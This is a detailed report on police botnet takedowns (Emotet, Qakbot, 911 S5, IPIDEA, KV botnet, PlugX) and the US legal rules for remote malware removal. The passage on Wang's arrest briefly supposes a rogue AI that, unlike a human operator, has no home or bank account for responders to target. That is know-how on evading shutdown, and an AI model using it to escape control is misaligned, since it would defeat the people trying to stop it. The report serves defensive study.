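Emotet's operators built a second botnet rather than recovering the old one from the police. G DATA (2021), the parent company of the firm that found the new file, wrote on 17 November that Emotet was using TrickBot's infrastructure and that Emotet's own botnet had apparently been destroyed for good. As far as anyone could tell, the redirected bots had not gone back to the operators, and the uninstaller had worked as the BKA intended.

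#### The people and the code

They could do this partly because most of them were free. Accounts differ on whether police arrested anyone. CyberScoop's *Law enforcement delivers final blow to Emotet* reported that the authorities had arrested several operators, and other press accounts mentioned two arrests in Ukraine. The officials involved did not report any arrests. A year after the operation, the Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine's *In 2021, cyberpolice conducted 9 international operations to expose hacker groups* (2022) still mentioned only that police had identified two Ukrainians who kept the infrastructure running. In July 2022, Bertram listed searches at the premises of one suspect and two witnesses, whom police then questioned. The Dutch officers told Computable that they had not arrested anyone yet. The officials' version is more reliable, because they would have had good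 reason to announce an arrest.

The two Ukrainians maintained servers, which other people could presumably take over doing. Emotet's author was still unidentified in June 2024, when European police appealed for information about a developer they called "Odd", according to Dark Reading's *Europol's Hunt Begins for Emotet Malware Mastermind*.

Emotet's source code had also survived. Compiling a modified program requires its source, so whoever built the new version that Sunday evening had kept a copy. The police had seized servers and backups, but a developer could have stored a copy on any laptop.

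Servers are also cheap to replace. The National Crime Agency found that, over two years, the group had spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure, while $10.5 million passed through its accounts on a single virtual currency platform. A group with that much money could have replaced 700 servers without much difficulty.

#### A second way in

Emotet's operators still had the people, code and money to start again from nothing by sending emails, as they had years earlier. They didn't have to, because TrickBot was already on many computers and could install whatever its own operators chose. The two groups had done business for years, with Emotet installing TrickBot. In November 2021, TrickBot installed Emotet instead. This probably explains why Emotet returned so quickly, more than why it returned at all.

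The police uninstaller removed only Emotet, so any cleaned computer that still had TrickBot could be reinfected as soon as the uninstaller finished. When a computer has two loaders, whoever controls the second can reinstall the first, however thoroughly it was removed. It is unclear how many of the computers that received the new Emotet were ones that police had cleaned in April, since TrickBot had other ways to spread.

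TrickBot had survived because an earlier takedown was incomplete. Microsoft and the US military's Cyber Command acted against it in 2020, but CyberScoop noted in April 2021 that it had resurfaced. To close off the second route, police would have had to take down both botnets together or get owners to remove everything Emotet had installed. They attempted the latter with the three-month delay, which relied on warnings reaching owners who mostly didn't know their computers were infected.

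In May 2024, as part of Operation Endgame, police acted against the loaders TrickBot, IcedID, Smokeloader, Bumblebee and Pikabot in the same week and arrested four suspects. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) presents this as a follow-up to the Emotet takedown.

### Emotet since its return

The second Emotet was active on and off for about a year and a half. *What's up with Emotet* (2023), by the Slovak security company ESET, reports that the botnet's operators wrote new modules, improved the old ones and put a lot of effort into making it harder for researchers to track. Their new caution fits an old saying in the field, quoted by the anti-abuse group Spamhaus, that takedowns without arrests merely produce "smarter criminals".

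They had more trouble regaining their role as a supplier to other criminals. For a long time the new botnet delivered little apart from Cobalt Strike. After one four-month break, it sent hundreds of thousands of emails a day and began installing IcedID. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* quotes an analysis by the security company Proofpoint, which took this as a sign that Emotet was fully functional again.

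The emails stopped in April 2023, without any announced police action against Emotet. In July ESET described the botnet as "silent and inactive", and thought the operators had probably failed to find an effective new way to infect computers. There appear to be no public reports of new campaigns since then. Emotet has now been inactive for more than three years, several times as long as after the 2021 police takedown. The developer may still have the code, but the operators would probably have to build a third botnet almost from scratch.

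## What did the FBI do to Qakbot, and how long did it last?

When Emotet became inactive in April 2023, Qakbot was the most common loader. *Ransomware gang QakBot resurfaces after Feds' botnet takedown* (Dissent, 2023) reports that Qakbot made up 30 percent of the loaders that the security company ReliaQuest observed in the first seven months of that year. In late August, in Operation Duck Hunt, the FBI and police in six other countries took control of the botnet and used it to shut down the malware. The botnet does not appear to have recovered. US prosecutors say its leader carried on without it and was still collecting shares of ransoms in January 2025.

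### Relays on victims' computers

Qakbot's ordinary bots reached the control server only through infected computers called supernodes, which relayed traffic through a second tier of servers. Each bot carried the addresses of 10 to 20 supernodes and worked through the list every one to four minutes, according to the FBI's warrant application (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). The operators rented the second-tier servers and the control server outside the United States.

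The relays were mostly home computers. Black Lotus Labs' *Qakbot*, a study by the research team of the telecoms company Lumen, found that more than a quarter of them were active for a day or less and half for a week or less. The operators replaced them by turning other victims' computers into relays, adding 70 to 90 a week while they were sending out infected emails, so any list of relay addresses to block was soon out of date. Lumen instead blocked traffic to the higher tiers, but only on its own network, and Qakbot was still running when the FBI acted in August.

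The relays also gave the FBI access to the botnet. Unlike most bots, a relay had to accept incoming connections, so an FBI computer could contact it without waiting for it to connect first.

### The operators' own computers

The FBI had been investigating Qakbot since 2011, according to The Record's *US, European agencies dismantle Qakbot network used for ransomware and scams*. At some point it got into much of the Qakbot group's infrastructure, including computers the administrators used, but the warrant application does not explain how. An FBI official told reporters that investigators had gained access to an online panel for monitoring and controlling the bots (Krebs on Security, 2023).

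One Qakbot administrator's computer held chats with ransomware groups and a file called "payments.txt", which listed victims and the fees the administrators had received for each. Another file, "license.txt", held information about cryptocurrency wallets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023), it was in a folder that Windows normally uses for system updates. The FBI used these files to find 20 wallets and seized about $8.6 million.

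That was probably a serious loss. In one chat the administrators' fee was 10 percent of a ransom, and in another it was 44 percent. The Justice Department linked the fees to ransoms of about $58 million between October 2021 and April 2023. Bajak and Dazio (2023), in *FBI and European partners seize major malware network*, reported the $58 million as the administrators' own takings, but in the court papers it seems to be the total that victims paid. If those two rates were typical, the administrators received between about $6 million and $26 million.

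#### Why the keys mattered

The FBI also obtained the keys that protected Qakbot's communications. Every bot contained the keys for encrypting its own traffic, so a researcher with a captured bot could already have worked out how to talk to the servers. Giving the bots orders was harder, because a server needed a certificate that could sign messages before it could interact with them, as Secureworks, a security company that was monitoring the botnet at the time, explains in *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot*. The defenders who fought Conficker and Sality faced a similar check and never got past it.

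Secureworks concluded that someone had obtained the certificates, and they most likely came from the administrators' computers. With them, the FBI could send commands that the bots couldn't distinguish from the operators' own. Seizing servers would not have been enough, because a replacement server without the certificate could have received the bots' traffic but not sent them commands.

### The takeover in August 2023

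The application set out four steps, which a magistrate judge in Los Angeles approved on 21 August:

1. The FBI would identify the computers currently serving as relays.
2. An FBI computer would contact each relay, using Qakbot's own commands and keys, and tell it to replace its relay module with one that the FBI had written. The new module contained a different encryption key, which locked the operators out.
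3. The FBI would tell the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of the second tier.
4. Ordinary bots would check in as usual, reach the FBI server through the relays, and receive an instruction to download an uninstaller.

The warrant also let the FBI copy encryption keys and server lists from infected computers in the United States. The FBI's server passed nothing on to Qakbot's operators, and it recorded the bots' addresses so that the owners could be notified.

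The FBI had to keep the relays running until the other bots had the file. Shutting them down first would have cut off both the operators and the FBI from most of the botnet. So for a while, the FBI ran its clean-up through computers whose owners did not know the machines were infected.

Secureworks saw the bots begin to receive the file at 23:27 UTC on Friday 25 August. At about the same time, the operators' servers stopped responding, and other servers replaced some of them. Latvian police took servers offline that day to coincide with the American action. In all, the agencies seized 52 servers in the United States and abroad, according to The Star's *US says it and partners have taken down notorious 'Qakbot' hacking network* (2023).

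### A file that told Qakbot to quit

The uninstaller was smaller than 14 kilobytes. Eckardt (2023), in *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis*, examined it for G DATA Advanced Analytics and found that it did only what was needed to stop a running copy of Qakbot. It sent the malware a command to quit through a channel that Qakbot's processes used to communicate with one another. Qakbot's developers had probably included that command for updates, so that a new version could shut down the old one.

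Qakbot's own method of hiding kept it from coming back after a restart. According to Eckardt, it removed its file from the disk and its entry from the Windows startup list while it was running, and restored them only when it detected that the user was shutting the computer down. A copy that had quit on command never restored them, so the next restart had nothing to launch. The FBI's file therefore didn't have to search the disk or delete anything, which made it less likely to damage something that belonged to the owner.

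The FBI told the court that it had tested the file extensively, but Eckardt found two situations in which it would fail:

- It relied on a Microsoft software component that some older Windows 7 and 8 computers lacked, and without the component it would crash.
- It arrived by a type of command that Qakbot's developers had added only in November 2022. Older bots replied with an error, and in Eckardt's tests the server ignored the error and sent the same command again.

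Eckardt thought both problems were minor because most people had newer versions of Windows, and a bot that survived would either have no working server to contact or reach one that the police controlled. That seems right, though a computer switched off for a month might also have missed the file because all its relays were gone.

The German police had left a disarmed Emotet running for three months so that they could find its victims. The FBI stopped Qakbot as soon as a bot fetched the file. This ended the infection sooner, but it meant a sinkhole could no longer reveal the victims, because a bot that has quit no longer contacts one, as the Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) points out. Shadowserver instead used the operators' database of infections, which the FBI had copied, and in September sent the addresses to national computer emergency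 teams and network owners.

### Machines identified and machines cleaned

The Justice Department announced that it had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Accounts of the operation differ considerably on what period the 700,000 figure covers.

| Source | What the figure of 700,000 counts |
|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Justice, warrant application | Computers with an active infection between September 2022 and 15 June 2023, identified by IP address |
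| Shadowserver Foundation | Infections recorded in the operators' database from July 2019 to August 2023 |
| Krebs on Security | Machines infected in the past year |
| The Record | Devices infected since 2008 |

The last row can't be right, because The Record also quotes FBI officials as saying there were millions of infections over the botnet's lifetime. The first two rows rest on better evidence but are hard to reconcile, because a database covering four years should list many more infections than records of nine months' activity. Perhaps the two sets of records happened to be similar in size, or officials used one round number for both. The database also includes some computers that security researchers had infected deliberately. Neither of the first two rows gives the number of computers still infected on 25 August.

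The number of computers the FBI cleaned is much smaller and less certain. Krebs on Security put it at "tens of thousands", as did Dark Reading's *Sprawling Qakbot Malware Takedown Spans 700,000 Infected Machines* (2023), which attributed the figure to the Justice Department. Bajak and Dazio wrote "thousands", and quoted a senior FBI official who called the number "fluid". The department's own announcement gives no figure, and the FBI does not appear to have published a final one. Some later accounts merged the two numbers. SoS-VO's *New QakBot Phishing Campaign Appears, Months After FBI Takedown*, for instance, says the operation freed all 700,000 machines.

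If "tens of thousands" is correct, the FBI had cleaned between 3 and 14 percent of the computers it had identified. Many of the others will no longer have been infected, because their owners had removed Qakbot or replaced the computers in the months before the operation, and few new computers were being infected. Qakbot's operators took a long break every summer, and in 2023 their emails had stopped around 22 June, according to Team Cymru's *Visualizing Qakbot Infrastructure Part II* (2023). The press reports also date from only four days into the operation, while the warrant let the FBI distribute its files in the United States for fourteen days, so computers that were off over that first weekend could still have received the uninstaller later.

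The 700,000 figure is therefore a fair measure of how many people Qakbot had harmed, but it tells us little about how well the uninstaller worked. To judge that, we would need to know how many bots were still checking in on 25 August and how many of those stopped, and neither number seems to be public.

### What the uninstaller left behind

Like the Emotet uninstaller, the FBI's file removed no other malware, including any that Qakbot had installed. Shadowserver knew of cases in which Emotet had installed Qakbot and others in which Qakbot appeared alongside Cobalt Strike, a tool criminals use to move through a network. Victims in either situation were still compromised after the FBI's file ran. If the other program was a loader, it could in principle have reinstalled Qakbot, much as TrickBot had brought back Emotet.

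The uninstaller also could not recover data the operators had already taken. Black Lotus Labs found that a bot sent about half of all the data it would ever send on the first day of an infection, and close to 90 percent by the seventh. Since the emails had stopped two months earlier, most of the computers the FBI reached had presumably already sent nearly all the data they ever would. Investigators did find more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials, and shared them with two websites where people can check whether theirs are included.

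The FBI acknowledged to reporters that the owners of cleaned computers saw no sign of the operation. Unless a warning reached them some other way, they had no reason to look for anything Qakbot had left behind.

### The operators carry on

Officials would not say in August 2023 whether they had arrested anyone. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the people behind Qakbot, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *FBI announces it has dismantled global network of hacked computers*. Dissent relays evidence that the group kept launching attacks that month while the authorities were seizing its servers, and Techzine notes that the group could still send emails in bulk.

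On 11 December, fifteen weeks after the takeover, Microsoft saw Qakbot itself in new emails. The senders posed as the US tax authority and wrote to companies in the hospitality industry. An attached PDF linked to an installer, which started Qakbot. This version had not been seen before and was generated on the day the campaign began, according to The Hacker News (2023). The security company Zscaler found that Qakbot was now a 64-bit program and encrypted its network traffic with AES, a standard cipher. The developers had evidently kept their source code, as Emotet's had. According to Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector*, this was the first Qakbot campaign since the takedown, and Microsoft described it as low in volume.

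#### The charges against the alleged leader

In May 2025 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, whom they accuse of developing Qakbot and leading the group behind it from 2008. They allege that after the takedown the group used other tactics "instead of a botnet" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*).

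The group's main method was the "spam bomb". Members picked a company, found out who its IT and administrative staff were, and signed an employee up for so many mailing lists that the inbox became unusable. Then they contacted the employee, posing as IT workers fixing the problem, and talked the employee into running malicious code or granting access. As before, the group passed the access to ransomware gangs and took a percentage of what the victim paid.

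Gallyamov allegedly still made large sums from ransomware after the takedown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025) lists a payment to him of 19.8 bitcoin on 17 January 2025, his alleged share of a ransom from a technology company in Pennsylvania. A week later he allegedly received another 9.4 bitcoin from an insurance company in Maryland. The first payment was larger in bitcoin than any of the six earlier shares in the indictment, all from before the takedown, and each bitcoin was worth several times what it had been in August 2023. The indictment lists no payments between March 2023 and January 2025. That gap might reflect a lean period after the takedown, but it is weak evidence because prosecutors choose their examples.

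In April 2025 the FBI seized about 30 more bitcoin from Gallyamov, along with more than $700,000 in another cryptocurrency. By May, the combined value of this and the earlier seizure was over $24 million, largely because the price of bitcoin had risen. Prosecutors asked a court to let them return the money to victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted* states that Gallyamov was not in custody and was believed to be in Russia. No court has tested the charges against him.

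### How much the operation achieved

Two experts' predictions from the day of the announcement have held up fairly well. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Bajak and Dazio that nothing in the operation would stop the group from rebooting Qakbot, but that "it takes a long time to recruit 700,000 PCs". Sandra Joyce of Mandiant, another security company, told Dark Reading that such groups "will recover and they will be back". The group produced a new Qakbot within four months but, if the indictment is right, went on to earn its money mainly by other means.

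The change probably made the group's work much harder. One round of infected emails could bring in thousands of computers, and the group could pick the ones worth selling. A spam bomb takes research and a conversation for each company, and it fails if the employee is suspicious. But a single large ransom can pay for many conversations, and the new method left no network of bots for the FBI to take over.

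The takedown's effect beyond Qakbot's own group is harder to judge. Spamhaus (2023) counted 16 percent fewer command servers across all botnets in the third quarter of 2023 and considered the takedown a contributing factor, but criminals also take time off in summer. Qakbot's operators did not normally return from their summer break before September, so the quiet in the first weeks after the operation is weak evidence too. Their failure to come back in strength that autumn is better evidence of an effect. Meanwhile, the ransomware groups that had bought access from Qakbot could buy it elsewhere, and a Mandiant analyst expected them to do so.

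## Why did ending 911 S5 depend on arresting its operator?

The proxy network 911 S5 had already closed once, in 2022, and come back under a new name, so the authorities had good reason to doubt that another closure would last while its operator was free. The alleged operator, YunHe Wang, lived in Singapore, and police there arrested him in May 2024. The operation also seized the network's servers and domains. By contrast, US prosecutors believe Qakbot's alleged leader is in Russia, where they cannot arrest him.

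### A free VPN that worked

According to Krebs on Security (2024), MaskVPN and DewVPN worked largely as advertised and let people browse anonymously. In the background, they also made each user's computer a residential proxy for 911 S5's paying customers.

This made the malware hard to notice, because people expect a VPN to run constantly and exchange a lot of data with distant servers. When Microsoft Defender identified PaladinVPN, another of the network's six programs, as a trojan, the vendor told customers to ignore the warning. VPNCentral's *FBI Advises Deleting PaladinVPN, DewVPN, MaskVPN, and More* adds that the vendor referred customers to VPNCentral's own review of the service.

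Many owners had never asked for a VPN. 911 S5 paid people to distribute its software, and they hid it in pirated programs and fake security updates for Flash Player. According to the FBI, the VPN and the relay then installed silently. These owners were even less likely to notice, since they had no reason to open the program.

### Why the traffic was hard to block

A criminal abroad who has stolen the card details of someone in Ohio can make a payment look normal to the bank by routing it through a proxy in the cardholder's town. In July 2022, 911 S5 let customers cycle through 150 such proxies for $28, or about 19 cents each.

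The network offered hundreds of thousands of computers a day, so its customers could easily replace a blocked address. A bank that blocked an address would also shut out the household using it and anyone the internet provider later assigned it to.

Other checks could still catch the fraud. Investigators first focused on 911 S5 because criminals in Ghana and the United States were using it to order goods with stolen cards from ShopMyExchange, an online shop run for the American military. The criminals placed about 2,525 orders worth $5.5 million. Fraud detection systems and federal investigators stopped most of these, and the loss was about $254,000, according to the Justice Department. Unemployment offices lost far more, and the department traced a confirmed loss of more than $5.9 billion to fraudulent claims from the network's addresses, or roughly $10,500 per claim.

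### Addresses, computers and money

Investigators associated 911 S5 with more than 19 million IP addresses in nearly 200 countries. These addresses accumulated over about eight years, so the number of computers must have been much smaller. The Justice Department says only that there were "millions" of computers. Krebs on Security mistakenly counts each address as a separate computer, for a total of 19 million.

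Only 613,841 of the IP addresses, about 3 percent, were in the United States. This is surprising because Krebs on Security describes the computers on sale as mostly American. Perhaps home IP addresses change less often in the United States than in many other countries, so each American computer added fewer addresses to the total.

The indictment alleges that Wang received about $99 million from selling access between 2018 and July 2022. This is less than 2 percent of the $5.9 billion lost to unemployment fraud. OCCRP's *US Targets Cybercriminals Linked to 911 S5 Botnet* attributes the $5.9 billion to unemployment claims and disaster loans together, but the Justice Department counts about 47,000 suspect loan applications separately. The network probably did not cause the whole loss, since some fraudsters would have rented proxies elsewhere without it.

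### Closed, renamed and dismantled

In July 2022 Krebs on Security published an article that named Wang as the owner of 911 S5. Ten days later the service closed, claiming it had been hacked. It reappeared in October 2023 as Cloud Router. By then US authorities had charged Wang in secret.

| Date | The network | The investigation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 911 S5 closes | |
| August 2022 | | Singapore police begin working with the FBI and Justice Department |
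| May 2023 | | A US court issues a warrant for Wang's arrest |
| October 2023 | The service returns as Cloud Router | |
| February 2024 | | The US asks Singapore to extradite Wang |
| May 2024 | Police seize servers and domains | Singapore police arrest Wang |

The operator may have kept his infected computers through the fifteen months offline. Cloud Router was associated with the same VPN brands, so a computer that still had MaskVPN could presumably have started relaying traffic again without a new infection. If police had seized only the servers in 2022, they might have achieved little more than the operator did by closing the service himself.

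In the May 2024 operation, which OCCRP says was called Tunnel Rat, police in the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers from both the old service and the new one. According to the Justice Department, the seizures ended Wang's attempt to rebuild and "closed the existing malicious backdoors". Police also searched homes, seized assets worth about $30 million and identified about $30 million more that they could seek to confiscate.

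Some of the VPN services may have stopped before the arrest. VPNCentral reports that PaladinVPN shut down unexpectedly on 15 May, nine days before the arrest, and that the other programs stopped working at around the same time. For unclear reasons, the vendor put PaladinVPN's domain up for sale for $10,000. The sale could have been a problem for the responders because, if the installed programs still contacted that domain for instructions, its buyer might have gained a way to reach them. The FBI seized the vendors' domains two weeks later.

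### Removal by hand

Police do not appear to have uninstalled anything remotely. The Justice Department credits the seizures with closing the backdoors, and neither it nor the FBI mentions sending a file or command to the infected computers.

Malwarebytes' *How to tell if a VPN app added your Windows device to a botnet* (2024) reproduces the FBI's instructions, which listed the six programs and told owners to look first for an uninstaller in the VPN's Start menu folder. If there was none, they were to look for the program under "Add or remove programs" in Windows. A reader of Krebs on Security asked how the FBI could be sure that the malware's own uninstaller would not reinstall it. The worry was reasonable, but with the servers gone, a surviving copy should have had no traffic to relay.

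No official seems to have explained why the police left removal to the owners. One possible reason is that some people had chosen to install the VPN and would have lost a program they used, whereas nobody wanted Emotet or Qakbot. Those users were also the most likely to learn of the infection, because their VPN had stopped working and its website now showed an FBI notice.

Someone who had received ShineVPN with a pirated game would have seen neither sign. Unless they came across the FBI's list, the program probably stayed on their computer. There appears to be no public figure for how many owners removed it, so people outside the investigation can't tell how much of the network remains as dormant software.

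### What gave investigators a target

Wang allegedly earned far more than the people who ran Emotet, but he put much of the money into assets that police could find. The indictment lists 21 properties in five countries, more than a dozen bank accounts, over two dozen cryptocurrency wallets, a Ferrari and a Rolls-Royce. Real estate can't be moved out of a country when police take an interest in it, whereas an operator can rent a new server in minutes.

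The payments and companies also led to other people. On 28 May the US Treasury sanctioned Wang, his associates Jingping Liu and Yanni Zheng, and three companies that Wang owned or controlled. The Record's *Botnet down and administrator arrested in 911 S5 case, FBI says* identifies the companies as Thai businesses. According to Krebs on Security, the men allegedly used companies to launder the proceeds.

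Wang's arrest depended most on where he lived. He is a Chinese citizen who also gained citizenship of St Kitts and Nevis by investing there. An American request to arrest him in China would probably have failed. But he had held a Singapore employment pass since 2022, and Singapore has an extradition treaty with the United States, as Gutzy Asia's *Singapore to extradite Chinese national to US over alleged worldwide botnet cybercrime* (2024) notes. He was still living there almost two years after Krebs on Security had named him. The indictment was sealed until the day of his arrest, so he may not have known how much danger he was in.

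The arrest and the seizures were part of the same operation, so their effects are hard to separate. The best available comparison is the 2022 closure, when the operator, Wang, kept his freedom and his money, and the service returned. Since his arrest, there seem to have been no reports of a third version, even though the authorities did not announce the arrest of either associate. This suggests that the business depended heavily on Wang. Responders could exploit that dependence because he had a home and a bank account, which a rogue AI might not have.

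### Wang's case in Singapore

In August 2026, more than two years after his arrest, Wang was still in custody awaiting the hearing that decides whether Singapore can extradite him to the United States, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026). He faces four charges of fraud and money laundering in Texas, with a maximum sentence of 65 years, but no trial has begun.

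The judgment concerned a narrower dispute over seized property. Police had taken 50 items during the arrest, and in February 2025 Wang asked a magistrate to rule that they had unlawfully seized 12 of them, which were bank cards, phones, storage drives and computer equipment. He argued that the American request was too vague for the police to know what to take. The magistrate disagreed, and Wang lost again in the High Court.

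The Court of Appeal dismissed Wang's case in July 2026 and published its reasons in August. It found that the magistrate had lacked the power to hear the application, and that Wang had no arguable case anyway. *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings* (Lum, 2026) reports that the court also found that Singapore's officers may rely on the requesting country's account of what to seize unless clear material shows that it is wrong. They do not have to investigate the alleged crimes themselves first. This reasoning would help responders in similar cases.

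Lum writes that Wang has repeatedly objected to extradition. If the magistrate rules against him at the hearing, he can ask Singapore's High Court to review that decision too, according to the court's ruling in *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026). A trial could therefore be a long way off. The delay matters more to the network's victims than to the network itself, since Wang can hardly rebuild the business from custody. But if Singapore refused to extradite him and released him, he would still know how to start again.

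### IPIDEA and its free operators

In January 2026 Google used legal action to take domains from IPIDEA, a residential proxy network based in China. The internet companies Cloudflare and Lumen and the proxy-tracking firm Spur helped. IPIDEA paid app developers, typically per download, to include its software in their products. CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* mentions no arrests.

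Before the action, Lumen saw an average of 8.5 million proxies a day connecting to IPIDEA's servers. Immediately afterwards it saw about 5 million, a drop of roughly 40 percent. The operators had lost millions of devices but could still sell access to the rest.

They could also replace lost capacity without infecting more computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that, after the IPIDEA disruption, proxy operators whose botnets had shrunk bought capacity from competitors and resold it, so their services could look intact to customers. An operator needs money, business contacts and the freedom to make such a deal. Wang presumably had the money and contacts before May 2024, but afterwards he was in custody and the authorities had seized or were pursuing much of his property.

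The comparison probably overstates how much an arrest would have hurt IPIDEA. Google left many of the network's servers reachable, whereas police seized the backbone of 911 S5. IPIDEA also controlled a group of brands that appeared independent, and might have survived the arrest of any one manager.

Wang's arrest also did little to reduce the wider supply of residential proxies. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in June 2026 on research by the Digital Citizens Alliance, an internet-safety group. The research put the number of American connections used by proxy services at twenty million, more than thirty times the number of American addresses linked to 911 S5, though the two figures may not count quite the same thing. In November, according to Krebs on Security, Google and its partners dismantled another proxy botnet, made up of more than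 1.3 million television boxes sold with the malware already installed, so their owners did not have to download a free VPN to be infected.

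## What allows police to change software on other people's computers?

Police left computer owners to remove the 911 S5 software, but they stopped Emotet and Qakbot themselves, without the owners' agreement. In many countries, changing data on someone else's computer without permission is a crime, even when the data is malware. In 2024, Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, wanted to disable two foreign-run botnets on Canadian servers, home routers and devices such as doorbells. Wiping data from these machines would probably have counted as criminal mischief (The Hacker News, 2026), so CSIS first obtained a warrant from a federal judge.

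American courts have approved many operations that change software on other people's computers. In 2011, a court let the government pause malware on infected computers. Since 2016, a single judge has been able to authorise changes to computers across the country.

### Coreflood, 2011

Coreflood recorded what people typed, and its operators used the stolen passwords to take money from bank accounts. In April 2011 the US government seized its five command servers and 29 domain names. The seizure alone would not have stopped the theft, because a Coreflood bot that received no response from its server kept running and collecting information.

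Prosecutors therefore also filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants and obtained a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue quickly to prevent harm while a case continues. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, the order let the government reply to infected U.S. computers with a command that temporarily stopped Coreflood. Owners could opt out, and officials promised not to look at anything stored on the machines.

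The Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit, ran the replacement servers. Its president, Barry Greene, told Krebs on Security (2011) that officials wanted to make the program exit but not uninstall it. "Baby steps," he said. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still called the plan "an extremely sketchy action to take".

The pause itself helped, because Coreflood's operators had kept ahead of antivirus software by releasing new versions, and a stopped copy could not update. The FBI and internet providers also warned victims. By the time the court extended the order, the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90 percent in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*. An FBI agent later put the reduction at more than 95 percent. He testified that the replacement servers had by then uninstalled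 Coreflood from 19,000 computers whose owners had agreed in writing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*. The percentages may be slightly too high, because the government apparently counted the computers that contacted its servers, and a paused copy makes no contact until it starts again.

### One warrant for 94 districts

A criminal search warrant normally covers only the judge's own district, one of 94 in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) reports that in 2013 the Justice Department argued that a large botnet investigation would probably need action in all 94 districts, and that nobody could coordinate that many warrants at once. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* recounts that an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect on 1 December 2016, after a three-year review.

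The new provision, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), lets a magistrate judge authorise remote searches, and the seizure or copying of data, outside the judge's district. Police must be investigating the crime of damaging computers by knowingly sending code or otherwise gaining access to them. The computers they search must have been damaged without authorisation and be in five or more districts. Infection counts as damage because the law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system.

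The rule covers searching, seizing and copying, but does not mention deleting. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, a sworn statement about a botnet of home routers, an FBI agent explained how the government justifies deletion. The malware is evidence of a crime, and the infected router is a tool for committing one. Police may seize such a tool even from an innocent owner, and deleting the malware remotely is less intrusive than taking the router away.

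Calling deletion a "seizure" is odd, since the owner still has a working router. But the argument also limits what the police can do, because if deletion is a seizure, they need a warrant for it. The committee that drafted the amendment expected investigators to install software on many victims' computers under one warrant, though it wrote about searching those computers and seizing information.

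The FBI used Rule 41 in 2017 to sinkhole Kelihos. Redirecting a peer-to-peer botnet changes the peer list on each infected machine, so this too required a warrant. Agents could collect only IP addresses and routing information, and could not block a computer's internet access, according to *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* (Peterson, 2017). In April 2021 the FBI went further and deleted web shells, small programs that let hackers control a server remotely, from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers. SearchSecurity reports that it did so without the owners' consent.

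In its operation against Cyclops Blink, a botnet that Russian military intelligence allegedly ran, the FBI removed the malware only from the devices that controlled the others. This cut off control of thousands of other infected devices without the FBI having to access them.

### The terms of the Qakbot warrant

The Qakbot warrant applied only to infected computers in the United States. It allowed the FBI to copy the malware's encryption keys and server lists, along with the IP addresses and routing information needed to check whether the operators still controlled a computer. It forbade agents to seize physical property, copy other content or alter how a computer worked, except as the affidavit described.

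That exception mattered because the warrant's list of things to seize does not include the Qakbot malware itself. The authority to replace the relay module and send the uninstaller came from the affidavit, the FBI's account of its plan, which the judge approved. When the FBI applied to clean the home routers less than four months later, the list of seizures did include deleting the malware.

Rule 41 also requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt. For a remote search, they may use any method reasonably likely to reach the person. In practice, the FBI asks internet providers to pass on the notice and posts another on its website. In the Qakbot case, the FBI asked to delay notice until thirty days after the operation ended. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the botnet's operators would probably have learned of any warning to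 the owners and could have destroyed evidence or fled.

Botnet operators do sometimes fight back. In a later operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, the Chinese hackers behind it tried to stop the FBI but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. But delaying notice to owners also delays their clean-up.

### Three later removals

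#### The KV botnet

In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malware from hundreds of American home and small-office routers. The Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon had used the infected routers, called the KV botnet, to disguise attacks on communications, energy and water systems as ordinary local traffic. Most of the routers were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates.

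The FBI found the routers by sending a command that only infected ones would respond to. It then made the malware delete itself and changed settings to make reinfection harder. The FBI had already tested the deletion on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had identified in the botnet and found that it didn't affect legitimate files.

The FBI designed its changes to the routers to be temporary. Restarting a router reversed them and left it as vulnerable as before, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. A restart also removed the malware, but most owners didn't know they had any reason to restart. A permanent change would have protected the routers for longer, but it would have been more intrusive and harder for owners to undo. The FBI instead urged owners to replace the routers.

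#### PlugX

PlugX is spying software, and one version of it spread between Windows computers on USB sticks. Every copy of this version contacted the same IP address. The French security company Sekoia found the server at that address in September 2023, and French police had control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. French police and Sekoia worked out how to use the malware's built-in self-delete command to remove it from infected computers, and the FBI adopted their method, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

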